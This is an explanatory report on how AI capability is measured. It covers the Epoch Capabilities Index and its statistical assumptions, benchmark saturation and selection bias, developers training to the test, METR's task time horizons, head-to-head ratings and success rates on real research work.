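Newer models are better, so a single number that measures progress over several years should rise with release date. The number is less useful to a buyer choosing between models from the same month, because differences in age no longer separate them. Adjusting for release date cut the main factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so it is unclear how much less useful the number is.

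### A general ability plus special ones

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied individual answers instead of benchmark averages. They used answers from more than 4,000 open models on the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. They compared six accounts of how abilities might be organised, fitting each to many random samples of items.

In the table, misfit measures how badly an account reproduces the correlations between items, so lower is better. The last column uses answers held back from the fit, and gives the chance that the account assigns a higher probability of being right to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

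| Account of ability | Abilities per model | Misfit | Right answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unrelated ability per benchmark | 6 | 0.09 | 95% |
| One general ability | 1 | 0.06 | 90% |
| Benchmark abilities with a common cause | 7 | 0.05 | 94% |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 6 | 0.05 | 73% |
| General ability plus unrelated special ones | 7 | 0.05 | 95% |
| General ability plus correlated special ones | 7 | 0.04 | 77% |

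An account with one general ability reaches 90%, and adding a special ability for each benchmark raises this to 95%. The most flexible account reproduces the correlations best but predicts new answers poorly, a sign that it fits noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer a general ability plus unrelated special ones, though some items are still more closely related than this account can explain.

The special abilities matter most when training improves one skill at the expense of another. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with a gain of 1.82 units in the ability specific to an instruction-following test. It was also associated with a loss of 1.03 units in the ability specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, although that estimate is much less stable. General ability was only 0.22 units lower. By contrast, a tenfold increase in parameters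 raised general ability by 1.05 units and the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, by 0.52, but barely changed the abilities specific to the reasoning tests.

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by estimated general ability, after accounting for differences in who submitted them and how they were trained. The new ranking correlated with the leaderboard's at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But of the top 1% (about 40 models), only one kept its place. Models at the very top of a leaderboard are likely to have been lucky or unusually well suited to its tests, so a single average is least reliable for picking the best model. Many of these open models are variants of the same few originals, and the result may not apply to frontier models.

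### Adding people to the scale

People's scores fit a shared scale much worse than models' scores do. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can reproduce both patterns.

Researchers have extended the ECI to measure four skills and to include human groups, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a weight for every skill. A test-taker's expected score depends on the weighted sum of their skills minus the benchmark's difficulty, so strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The four skills appear to be abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and the kind of question answering tested by older benchmarks, judging by the benchmarks that depend most on each.

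In August 2026 the best models scored above every human group on the science skill and about level with skilled generalists on agentic work. On abstract reasoning they had probably passed average people but not experts. The science result is due in large part to the tests, which reward recall across a whole field more than the ability to do research. Even so, whether AI has passed humans depends on the skill, and a single index hides this.

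The four-skill version predicted held-out scores far better than a one-number version, though some of the improvement may come from including people, whom a single scale fits badly. It also needs stronger assumptions, because only 6% of the possible scores exist and repeated fits without extra information found different sets of skills. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently. A single number is cruder but much easier to estimate from such sparse data.

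### Does capability have a unit?

Even if one number ranks models well, the distances between models may not mean much. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, and Epoch AI likewise treats equal steps on the ECI as equal gains in capability, at least in theory. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that nothing in the scores supports this.

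The objection is easiest to see by rewriting the scale. Define a new measure X that doubles with every 5 ECI points, so X = 2^(ECI/5), and apply it to both models and benchmarks. On the original scale, a model's odds of success are e^(α(C − D)). On the new one, they are

(X of the model / X of the benchmark)^(5α/ln 2).

The two formulas describe progress very differently, but they predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could be evidence for one over the other.

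| Model | ECI | X, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 446 |

Steady growth on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth on X. The step from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore 1.2 times as large as the previous step on the ECI, but about 29 times as large on X.

We can't tell from people's impressions of the models which scale is right. When Ho and colleagues included data from before 2023, GPT-4 scored about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 about 1.0 above GPT-4. Yet many people found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that people noticed the later jump less because it came in many small releases, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable because the data are sparse. The critic argues that the distances come from the statistical model's assumptions and need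 not match anyone's sense of progress.

Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence tests. The gap between IQs of 100 and 115 equals the gap between 115 and 130 only because test designers define the scale that way. Stricter methods don't fully solve the problem. Rasch's equal-slope model gives a consistent unit, but that unit measures success at answering questions, which may not be proportional to skill in the subject. Mokken scaling doesn't assume that all items follow the same curve, but it can only rank the test-takers.

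### What survives the objection

Stretching the scale never changes which of two models is ahead. It also doesn't change predicted scores, as long as the benchmark curves are adjusted to match, so an analyst can still use the ECI to estimate how a model will do on a test it hasn't taken.

Some claims about pace also hold when the scale is stretched. A smooth stretch multiplies the rate of progress just before and just after a given date by the same factor, so a sudden doubling remains a doubling. But a suitable stretch can turn gradual acceleration into steady growth, and it can change the ratio between average rates over several years. To attribute a sharp change of pace like the one in 2024 to the scale, a critic has to argue that the scale itself bends at that level of capability. The post argues this on the grounds that many new benchmarks of that time focused on reasoning.

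The ECI's spacing may also be useful for forecasting. A straight line on the ECI would give a different forecast from a straight line on X, so a forecaster has to choose a scale. If straight lines on the ECI keep predicting later models' scores well, that is a reason to use it, even if its points have no deeper meaning.

The scores give only weak evidence about the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a clipped straight line, which rises at a constant rate from 0% to 100% and is flat outside that range. R² was 0.868 for the clipped line and 0.864 for the S-curve, and both typically missed the actual score by about 10 percentage points. These R² values are higher than the averages for single benchmarks because they also count differences in difficulty between benchmarks. AIC and BIC, two standard criteria for choosing between statistical models, favoured the S-curve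 by 18 points. That would usually be a clear margin, but both criteria normally assume independent errors, and Claude's profile shows that the errors are related.

The two curves imply different capability gaps between the same scores. Going from 80% to 90% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60% on the clipped line, but twice as much on the S-curve, because the log-odds rise by 0.81 instead of 0.41. Overlapping benchmarks reduce the effect of this difference, since a model near the top of one test is often in the middle of another, where the curves are nearly the same. According to the post, using a different curve should therefore change the details of the ECI but not its broad trend. The post also reports a correlation of about 0.97 between the ECI and the models' simple rank order, so a plot of ranks looks much the same.

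A larger distortion is possible if the curves of harder benchmarks have a systematically different shape. The scale could then stretch or shrink as models improved, which would look like a change in the models.

Rare results could in principle show which curve best relates capability to benchmark scores. Chess rating systems switched from a bell-curve formula to a logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the old formula predicted. For AI benchmarks, the equivalent evidence is scores close to 0% and 100%, where a few lucky guesses or faulty items can affect the score more than the choice of curve does.

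## What can distort the combined scale, and can it run out too?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index as "saturation-proof". That is true when a single benchmark saturates, because a model's ECI then depends on the benchmarks where its scores still differ from those of other models. It would stop being true if new models scored close to the maximum on nearly all the benchmarks. Well before then, ECI values can be wrong because the choice of benchmarks is lopsided, models are trained specifically for them, or the links between them are weak.

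### Does the trend depend on which benchmarks go in?

Ho and colleagues refitted their scale 100 times, each time leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and the 95% interval across the refits ran from 0.43 to 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't seem to depend on any single benchmark. Anchoring the scale to a benchmark other than WinoGrande also changed the estimates very little.

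Leaving out benchmarks at random can't reveal a bias that the whole pool shares. Suppose a pool has 40 benchmarks, 30 that test mathematics and coding and 10 that test skills that improve half as fast. Any random half of the pool contains at least 10 mathematics and coding benchmarks, and usually about 15. Nearly every refit will therefore show similar rapid growth, and the small spread between refits will look reassuring even if the pool badly misrepresents the tasks people care about.

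Ho and colleagues think that their pool of benchmarks is probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning, and that its benchmarks often lack realism. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, but it needs scores between 0 and 1. That excludes tests such as WebDev Arena, which rate models on an Elo-style scale. WeirdML is one of 59 benchmarks in the index. Of Epoch AI's four capability measures, only the one based on WeirdML showed no acceleration.

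A more informative test would be to leave out every benchmark of one kind, such as mathematics, and see whether the trend changes. Anthropic did something similar when it refitted its own index without certain groups of benchmarks.

A subject's weight also depends on how many separate benchmarks cover it, since splitting a test in two roughly doubles its influence. Suppose a model's score on one benchmark implies an ECI of 150 and its score on another, equally informative one implies 156, so the combined estimate is 153. If the first benchmark's designers split it into halves that each count as much as the whole did, the estimate falls to 152, although the model's answers are the same. The error bar also shrinks, because the fit treats the halves as independent evidence.

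A model can get credit for the same skill twice because some benchmarks have more than one entry in Epoch AI's list. FrontierMath has four, one for each of two versions of its main part and of Tier 4. If a model has taken both versions of a part, only the newer one counts, so it can have up to two FrontierMath scores. ARC-AGI and OSWorld have two entries each. The paired tests differ in difficulty, so they aren't duplicates, but a model that is unusually good at abstract puzzles can do well on both ARC-AGI tests.

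### Training to the test and selective reporting

Developers can train a model for a particular benchmark or publish only its favorable scores. To look for signs of both, Ho and colleagues separated benchmarks on which any of eight large developers had ever published a score from those on which none had. They assumed that developers put their effort into the tests they report. To keep the two groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left 9 reported and 10 unreported ones. They then estimated every model's capability separately from each group.

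Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about 3 ECI points. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year's progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is slightly more than a fifth. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups and measured the gap between them. The p-values, meaning the probability that a random split produces a gap at least as large, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22.

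There is no clear evidence of inflation, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule it out. If the p-value of 0.22 came from an ordinary two-sided test, the standard error would be about 0.10 units and the 95% interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.31. If the test was one-sided, the upper end would be about 0.42. The result is hard to reconcile with inflation worth a full year of progress, but it is compatible with no inflation and with half a year's worth.

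The sorting is also crude. A company that publishes a score hasn't necessarily trained for that benchmark, and training for a reported mathematics test may raise scores on an unreported one. Both would make the measured gap smaller than the real effect. An average over all models can also hide a few developers who train for benchmarks much more than the rest. But inflation exaggerates the pace of progress only if it is growing. If it adds the same 0.12 units to every frontier model, the trend line moves up but doesn't get steeper.

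Selective reporting is easier to check when someone else runs the same test. Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, with its own results. The published scores were higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro (86.4% against 84.8%) and Qwen 3 (71.1% against 70.7%), and lower for Mistral Large (48.6% against 51.3%). All three differences are within the margin of error. The comparison covers only one model per developer on one benchmark, and it can't show which unflattering results companies never published.

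Epoch AI is more worried about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It cites some evidence that their developers train for benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the ECI understates how far these models are behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run WeirdML, supports this. It measures how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores on 17 benchmarks. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones.

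According to Epoch AI, open models have trailed closed models on the ECI by an average of four months since January 2026, close to the figure for public benchmarks. But Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 ECI points, which closed models would take almost seven months to gain at 14 points a year. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from how each analysis measures a lag.

The longer lag on private benchmarks may have causes other than training to the test. To keep their questions secret, some evaluators run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve the models with subtle faults. All three benchmarks that the post classes as reasoning tests are private, so the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from the effect of subject. OpenAI's access to many FrontierMath problems could also have made closed models look further ahead than they are. This problem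 affects comparisons between open and closed models more than the trend at the frontier, because the models that set ECI records are closed.

### Why the newest benchmarks seem harder than they are

When a hard benchmark is new, nearly all its scores are close to zero, which makes them a poor guide to its difficulty. For example, if a model with an ECI of 160 scores 2%, the benchmark's difficulty would be about 179 with a slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI's, but about 209 with a slope of 0.08, like WeirdML's. Scores near zero provide little evidence about the slope, so it is hard to tell which estimate is right.

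Ho and colleagues think the error usually makes new benchmarks seem too hard. Chance can cause this. On a 50-item test, a model with a true success rate of 1% will most likely get nothing right. Epoch AI enters a zero as 0.1%, which on a curve with a slope of 0.21 makes the benchmark look 11 ECI points harder than it is. If the model happens to solve one problem, its score of 2% makes the benchmark look only about 3 points too easy, so the estimated difficulty is too high on average.

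If the fit overestimates a benchmark's difficulty, the first good score on it raises that model's ECI too much. Epoch AI estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together, so the same score also lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty, which limits the error. The difficulty estimate becomes reliable only once several models have scores in the middle of the range.

### When few benchmarks are still in range

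A new frontier model may score close to the ceiling on most of the benchmarks it has taken. Suppose a model with an ECI of 170 has taken ten benchmarks, all with a slope of 0.2, and that scores typically miss the expected value by 10 percentage points. If all ten have a difficulty of 170, the model's expected score on each is 50%. If eight of them have a difficulty of 140, its expected score on those eight is 99.8%, and they contribute almost nothing to a least-squares estimate of its ECI. The table shows how the error in the ECI grows as fewer benchmarks remain in range. The last column shows how far the ECI rises if one in-range score is 10 percentage points too high, for example because the developer trained for that test.

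| Benchmarks in range | Standard error (ECI points) | Effect of one inflated score (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With only one benchmark in range, the index has become little more than that benchmark's score in different units.

In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the newest models have wider intervals. These intervals come from the older least-squares method, refit 500 times to resampled data.

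| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 156.5 | 154.6 to 158.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 | 5.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |

At a rate of 14 ECI points a year, Claude Fable 5's interval covers five and a half months of progress. Saturated benchmarks probably explain only part of this width. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at 150, so intervals also tend to widen as models move away from it. The scores available for each model must matter too, because Gemini 3 Flash and Muse Spark are less than one point apart, yet their intervals are 2.9 and 5.9 points wide.

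Epoch AI excludes the least reliable estimates by requiring four scores between 10% and 90% for a general ECI, and two between 5% and 95% for a separate index in mathematics or software engineering. Two can be enough for a single field partly because the general fit has already set the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, so the model's ability in that field is the only unknown. In principle, one score would be enough, but a second provides a check against a fluke.

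Even so, two scores at the edge of the permitted range leave a lot of uncertainty. With a slope of 0.2 and noise that shrinks towards the ceiling, as in Epoch AI's current method, two scores of 95% give a standard error of about 3.2 ECI points, compared with 1.4 for two scores of 50%.

The index could also run out under these rules. A model so capable that only three of its scores fell below 90% would get no ECI, and the trend would end with the weaker models before it.

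### Faulty items and benchmark reviews

Epoch AI's current Bayesian method gives more weight to scores near the ceiling, so the index depends less on the few benchmarks still in range. In the example with two benchmarks in range, the eight easy ones would supply almost two fifths of the information, and the standard error would fall from 1.4 to 1.1 points. But this extra precision is real only if Epoch AI knows where each benchmark's ceiling is.

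The next table shows the ECI an analyst would read off each benchmark's curve if 5% of the items on ARC-AGI and WeirdML were impossible and nobody had noticed.

| True ECI | ECI implied by ARC-AGI | ECI implied by WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 149.2 | 148.5 |
| 170 | 158.9 | 165.5 |

The same faulty items lower a model's ARC-AGI score by less than one point at an ECI of 150 and by 11 points at 170. In a full fit, other benchmarks would correct some of this error, but only if their own ceilings were right. Errors that had little effect when a benchmark was new can therefore lower the best models' ECI values years later.

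In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* announced Benchmark Reviews, Epoch AI's initiative to audit benchmarks and provide consistent information about their quality. Each review gives a verdict of "verified", "flawed" or "not enough info". A verdict alone doesn't correct the index. SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI labels as flawed, was among the 59 benchmarks in the September list. An error rate is more useful because Epoch AI can rescale the scores to account for it, as it did for the first version of FrontierMath.

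Repairing the faulty items is better still, because it also restores some of the benchmark's range. After the FrontierMath corrections in June 2026, Epoch AI had 338 problems left. But a benchmark with no faulty items can still be narrow, or developers can train for it.

### Weak links and shifting values

If few models have taken both old and new benchmarks, any peculiarity in those models' scores affects every comparison between older and newer models. Companies often announce results on benchmarks that no rival uses, and those results don't link their models to anyone else's.

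Differences in test setup are a particular problem for coding and other agentic tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that changing the scaffold alters scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. This distorts comparisons when the linking models use a better scaffold than the rest. If every model used the same poor scaffold, the benchmark would come out as harder, but the comparisons would be largely unaffected. Near the middle of the range, an 11-point change in score shifts the log-odds by about 0.44, which is more than the standard error of 0.33 for a link through one model and two 200-item tests. Adding more linking models won't help if they all share the same advantage.

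When Ho and colleagues relaxed their minimum of four scores per model, the capability estimates stayed broadly similar, but more of them were implausibly high or low.

New links also change the values of old models. In the earlier example, model B's scores of 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one put model C 6.19 units ahead of model A. If a fourth model scores 80% and 10% on the same tests, its results put the difference in difficulty at 3.58 units instead of 4.39. Counting the two links equally gives a difference of 3.99 and reduces C's lead over A to 5.78, even though nobody has retested either model.

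Epoch AI's published values change in the same way. The ECI of Claude 2, a model from 2023, fell from 119.9 in an earlier table to 119.5 in September 2026, while Mistral Medium 3's rose from 134.3 to 135.3. These changes are small compared with the models' error bars.

Changing how scores are defined can cause larger shifts. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the gap between o3 and GPT-5 at around 7 points, but in the September 2026 data it is 2.9. Epoch AI originally listed each reasoning setting separately and fixed GPT-5's "medium" setting at 150. It now combines the settings and takes a model's best score on each benchmark, so new evidence explains at most part of the difference.

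### What a maintainer has to keep supplying

With a slope of 0.2, a model's expected score rises from 10% to 90% over 22 ECI points, which takes frontier models about 19 months at 14 points a year. To keep four benchmarks in that range at all times, a maintainer needs to add at least roughly 2.5 a year, with difficulties spaced evenly ahead of the frontier. Keeping ten in range takes more than six a year. With slopes as shallow as WeirdML's, one new benchmark a year would keep the minimum of four in range, but each would measure models near its difficulty less precisely.

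In practice, the maintainer needs more than this, because some new benchmarks will turn out to be faulty, too easy or too hard for current models. The new ones must also cover a wide range of subjects. If they all test mathematics and coding because computers can grade the answers, the ECI will keep rising but will gradually become an index of those two fields.

Someone also has to run the new benchmarks on older models and on cheaper current ones, including many that will never set a record. Mid-range scores from these models link benchmarks best, and they make it possible to estimate a new benchmark's slope and difficulty before the frontier moves past it. The runs should use a consistent setup, and the published results should include those that developers would rather not publish. If progress were twice as fast, the minimum would rise from 2.5 to five new benchmarks a year, and there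 would be half as much time to test each one while it was still in range.

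## What other measures still work when a benchmark is saturated?

When the best models all score near a benchmark's ceiling, evaluators can measure something other than the share of right answers. Most of these alternatives also have limits, and several have too few tasks that the best models fail, just as benchmarks do.

| Measure | What it reports | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The length of task a model completes half the time | Too few tasks are long enough for the best models to fail |
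| Head-to-head rating | How often a model beats other models | Judges can't tell which answer is better |
| Average of replaced tests | The mean score on a changing set of tests | The series breaks at each change |
| Unsolved or open-ended problems | Problems solved, or improvement over a record | Most models score zero |
| Results on real work | Success rates, or hours saved | The work itself changes, and each measurement is expensive |
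| Described demand levels | The hardest level at which a model succeeds half the time | Too few items at the top level |
| Transcript judging | How a model's right answers compare with older models' | A new kind of model solves tasks differently |
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text | It misses what a model learns after pre-training |

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. A model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With β for the fall in log-odds each time a task's length doubles, the curve is

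chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the task's length in human time and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β is 0.6, for example, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 80% of 24-minute tasks.

This is the same S-curve as for a benchmark, with the time a task takes people in place of difficulty. That time is measured from people, so it doesn't shift when new models arrive, unlike a benchmark's difficulty on the combined scale.

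The horizon describes task difficulty, and a model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes by one of METR's estimates. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

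### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the error bars. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated time horizon to 2.3 times.

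The new tasks also changed the trend:

| Model | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on the new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

A time horizon is measured in familiar units, but it still depends on which tasks are in the suite. The time horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 4.7 doublings apart on METR's old suite and 5.9 on its new one. Across all models since 2023, the estimated doubling time is 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, though a 21% shorter doubling time means progress is about 26% faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

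METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* called the expanded suite "now nearly saturated". That month METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are about 3.6 doublings apart, or nearly 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how this affects a forecast. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the record would rise from about five hours, set by Opus 4.5, to 24 hours by the end of 2026. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from almost no progress since Opus 4.5 to nearly three times the year-end forecast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the apparent acceleration of those months could have been a statistical artifact.

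METR can bracket a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks. Suppose that all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours and that β is 0.6. A model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 65% of them, and a model with a 32-hour horizon on 77%. Doubling the horizon would therefore add about four successes, or about 1.4 standard errors.

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached this limit in May 2026. METR estimated the model's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder, notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. METR now warns on its page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

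A suite can measure stronger models if the time horizon is set at a higher success rate. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are shorter than its 50% horizons. With a β of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% has an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours, where the suite has more tasks. The threshold can't be raised much further, because a high threshold makes the result sensitive to faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks are impossible, no model can reach 99% at any length. METR cites this problem, and the large number of very short tasks needed, as reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon.

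*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

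The update also included more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR's longer tasks make it possible again to measure some further progress on work that a computer can check, but a single time horizon can't also cover work that depends on judgment.

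### How far to trust the human times

Measurements of how long people take are weakest for the longest tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. Timing people on such tasks is expensive, and becomes more expensive as models improve.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, which widened the intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

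The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It is more robust than the horizons themselves because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, which leaves the ratios between models unchanged. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, the measured times for those tasks would be too short relative to the easier ones, and the estimated doubling time would be too long. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

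Even with exact human times, the same proportional increase in time horizon might not always reflect the same improvement in AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* drops METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In results from 26 models on the 228 tasks, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Most of that rise was in the range where difficulty hardly changes, so it probably took less improvement than a tenfold rise does today.

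Witkin makes a more basic objection in *Against the METR graph*, that the tasks are contrived and the people METR timed were a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work: a computer scores them, no other people or agents are involved, and few penalize mistakes. It also says that its human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. These objections limit what a result of "12 hours" tells us about office work. They are weaker objections to the claim that one model can do longer tasks of this kind than another.

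### Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

A rating system needs no answer key. On WebDev Arena, for example, users see two websites that different models built from the same request, and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In the Elo system, which chess made familiar, the chance that model A beats model B is

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

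where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. This is the logistic curve again, with an opponent's rating in place of a benchmark's difficulty.

Ratings have no fixed ceiling because the opponents improve too. If each new model beats the last 64% of the time, the top rating rises by 100 points per release for as long as that continues. Old and new models don't have to be compared directly, because a chain of opponents can link them, just as shared models link benchmarks in stitching.

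However, a rating only predicts how often a model would win against others on the requests that users happened to make. A rating of 1,500 doesn't show whether the model can repair a program or prove a theorem.

Those requests can saturate as well. Suppose one model would win 76% of the votes on demanding requests, a lead of 200 points. If half of the requests are so easy that both answers are equally good, voters will split evenly on that half. The overall win rate will then drop to 63% and the lead to 92 points, though neither model has changed. Voters may also judge by length or style when they can't tell which answer is right, and this happens more often as models come to know more than the voters. In that case the ratings keep changing, but they measure which style voters prefer rather than which model is more capable.

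### Averages whose tests change

Some organizations publish an average score over several benchmarks and replace the ones that saturate. Artificial Analysis does this with its Intelligence Index. When version 4 of the index changed the tests, the top score fell from 73 to 50, even though no model had become weaker.

An invented example shows why averages from the two versions can't be compared directly. A model scores 95, 92, 60 and 45 on four tests, for an average of 73. The maintainer drops the first two tests, which are nearly saturated, and adds two harder ones on which the model scores 65 and 30. Its average is now 50. Subtracting 23 points from every model's old average wouldn't make the two versions comparable, because a weaker model that also scored above 90 on the dropped tests might score 10 and 5 on the new ones, and its average would fall by more than 40 points.

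The maintainer can keep the record continuous by running old models on the new tests, but must repeat this each time the tests change, and some old models are no longer available. Within one version, the average is simple, easy to check, and works well for comparing this month's models. Like a single benchmark, it works poorly for showing a trend over several years, in this case because its scale changes whenever the tests do.

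### Harder, renewed and open-ended tests

Evaluators usually respond to saturation by writing a harder benchmark. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* notes that writing and checking tasks takes so much time and money that evaluators have trouble keeping pace with frontier models. Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, update their questions regularly. This keeps answers from leaking, but each new batch may be harder or easier than the last, so a change in score can come from the questions rather than the model.

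Unsolved problems have no solutions to leak, and a benchmark made of them won't saturate soon. But scores start near zero, where estimates of a model's ability are imprecise. GPT-6 Astra solved about two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, so the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 0.8% to 10%, or 2.6 units of log-odds. At a score of 50% on the same number of problems, the interval would span only 0.9 units. One run can also cost about $20,000, at up to $300 per problem. Once someone publishes a solution, models can learn it, and the problem is no longer usable.

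*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that for a goal such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero, however low, would be transformative, and raising it further would matter less. Open problems are therefore useful for detecting when models cross a threshold, but they are a poor measure of how fast models are approaching it.

Tasks with a graded result and no maximum avoid all-or-nothing scoring. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements. METR uses the contest to measure an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person overtakes a model in how much improvement each gets for the same money.

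METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work per 1% of speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, a figure METR considers very uncertain. Six AI models then tried to improve on a record set in March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, but the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

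An open-ended task has no maximum score, but it can still be so hard that it doesn't distinguish between weaker models. METR can't tell GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 apart on this one. The task would have been easier if the models had started from an early, slow version of the program, where improvements were easier to find, but then they could also have copied published solutions.

### Measuring results on real work

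A company that uses AI agents for its work can record how often they succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* sorts research tasks by the time they would take a human. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours and doubled to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. In log-odds, these are gains of 1.3 and 1.0. Both October rates are in the middle of the range, where a score is most informative, and nobody has to write new tasks because they come from the company's own work.

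Naam prefers such data because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out the messier parts of a job. An average can hide large differences between types of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

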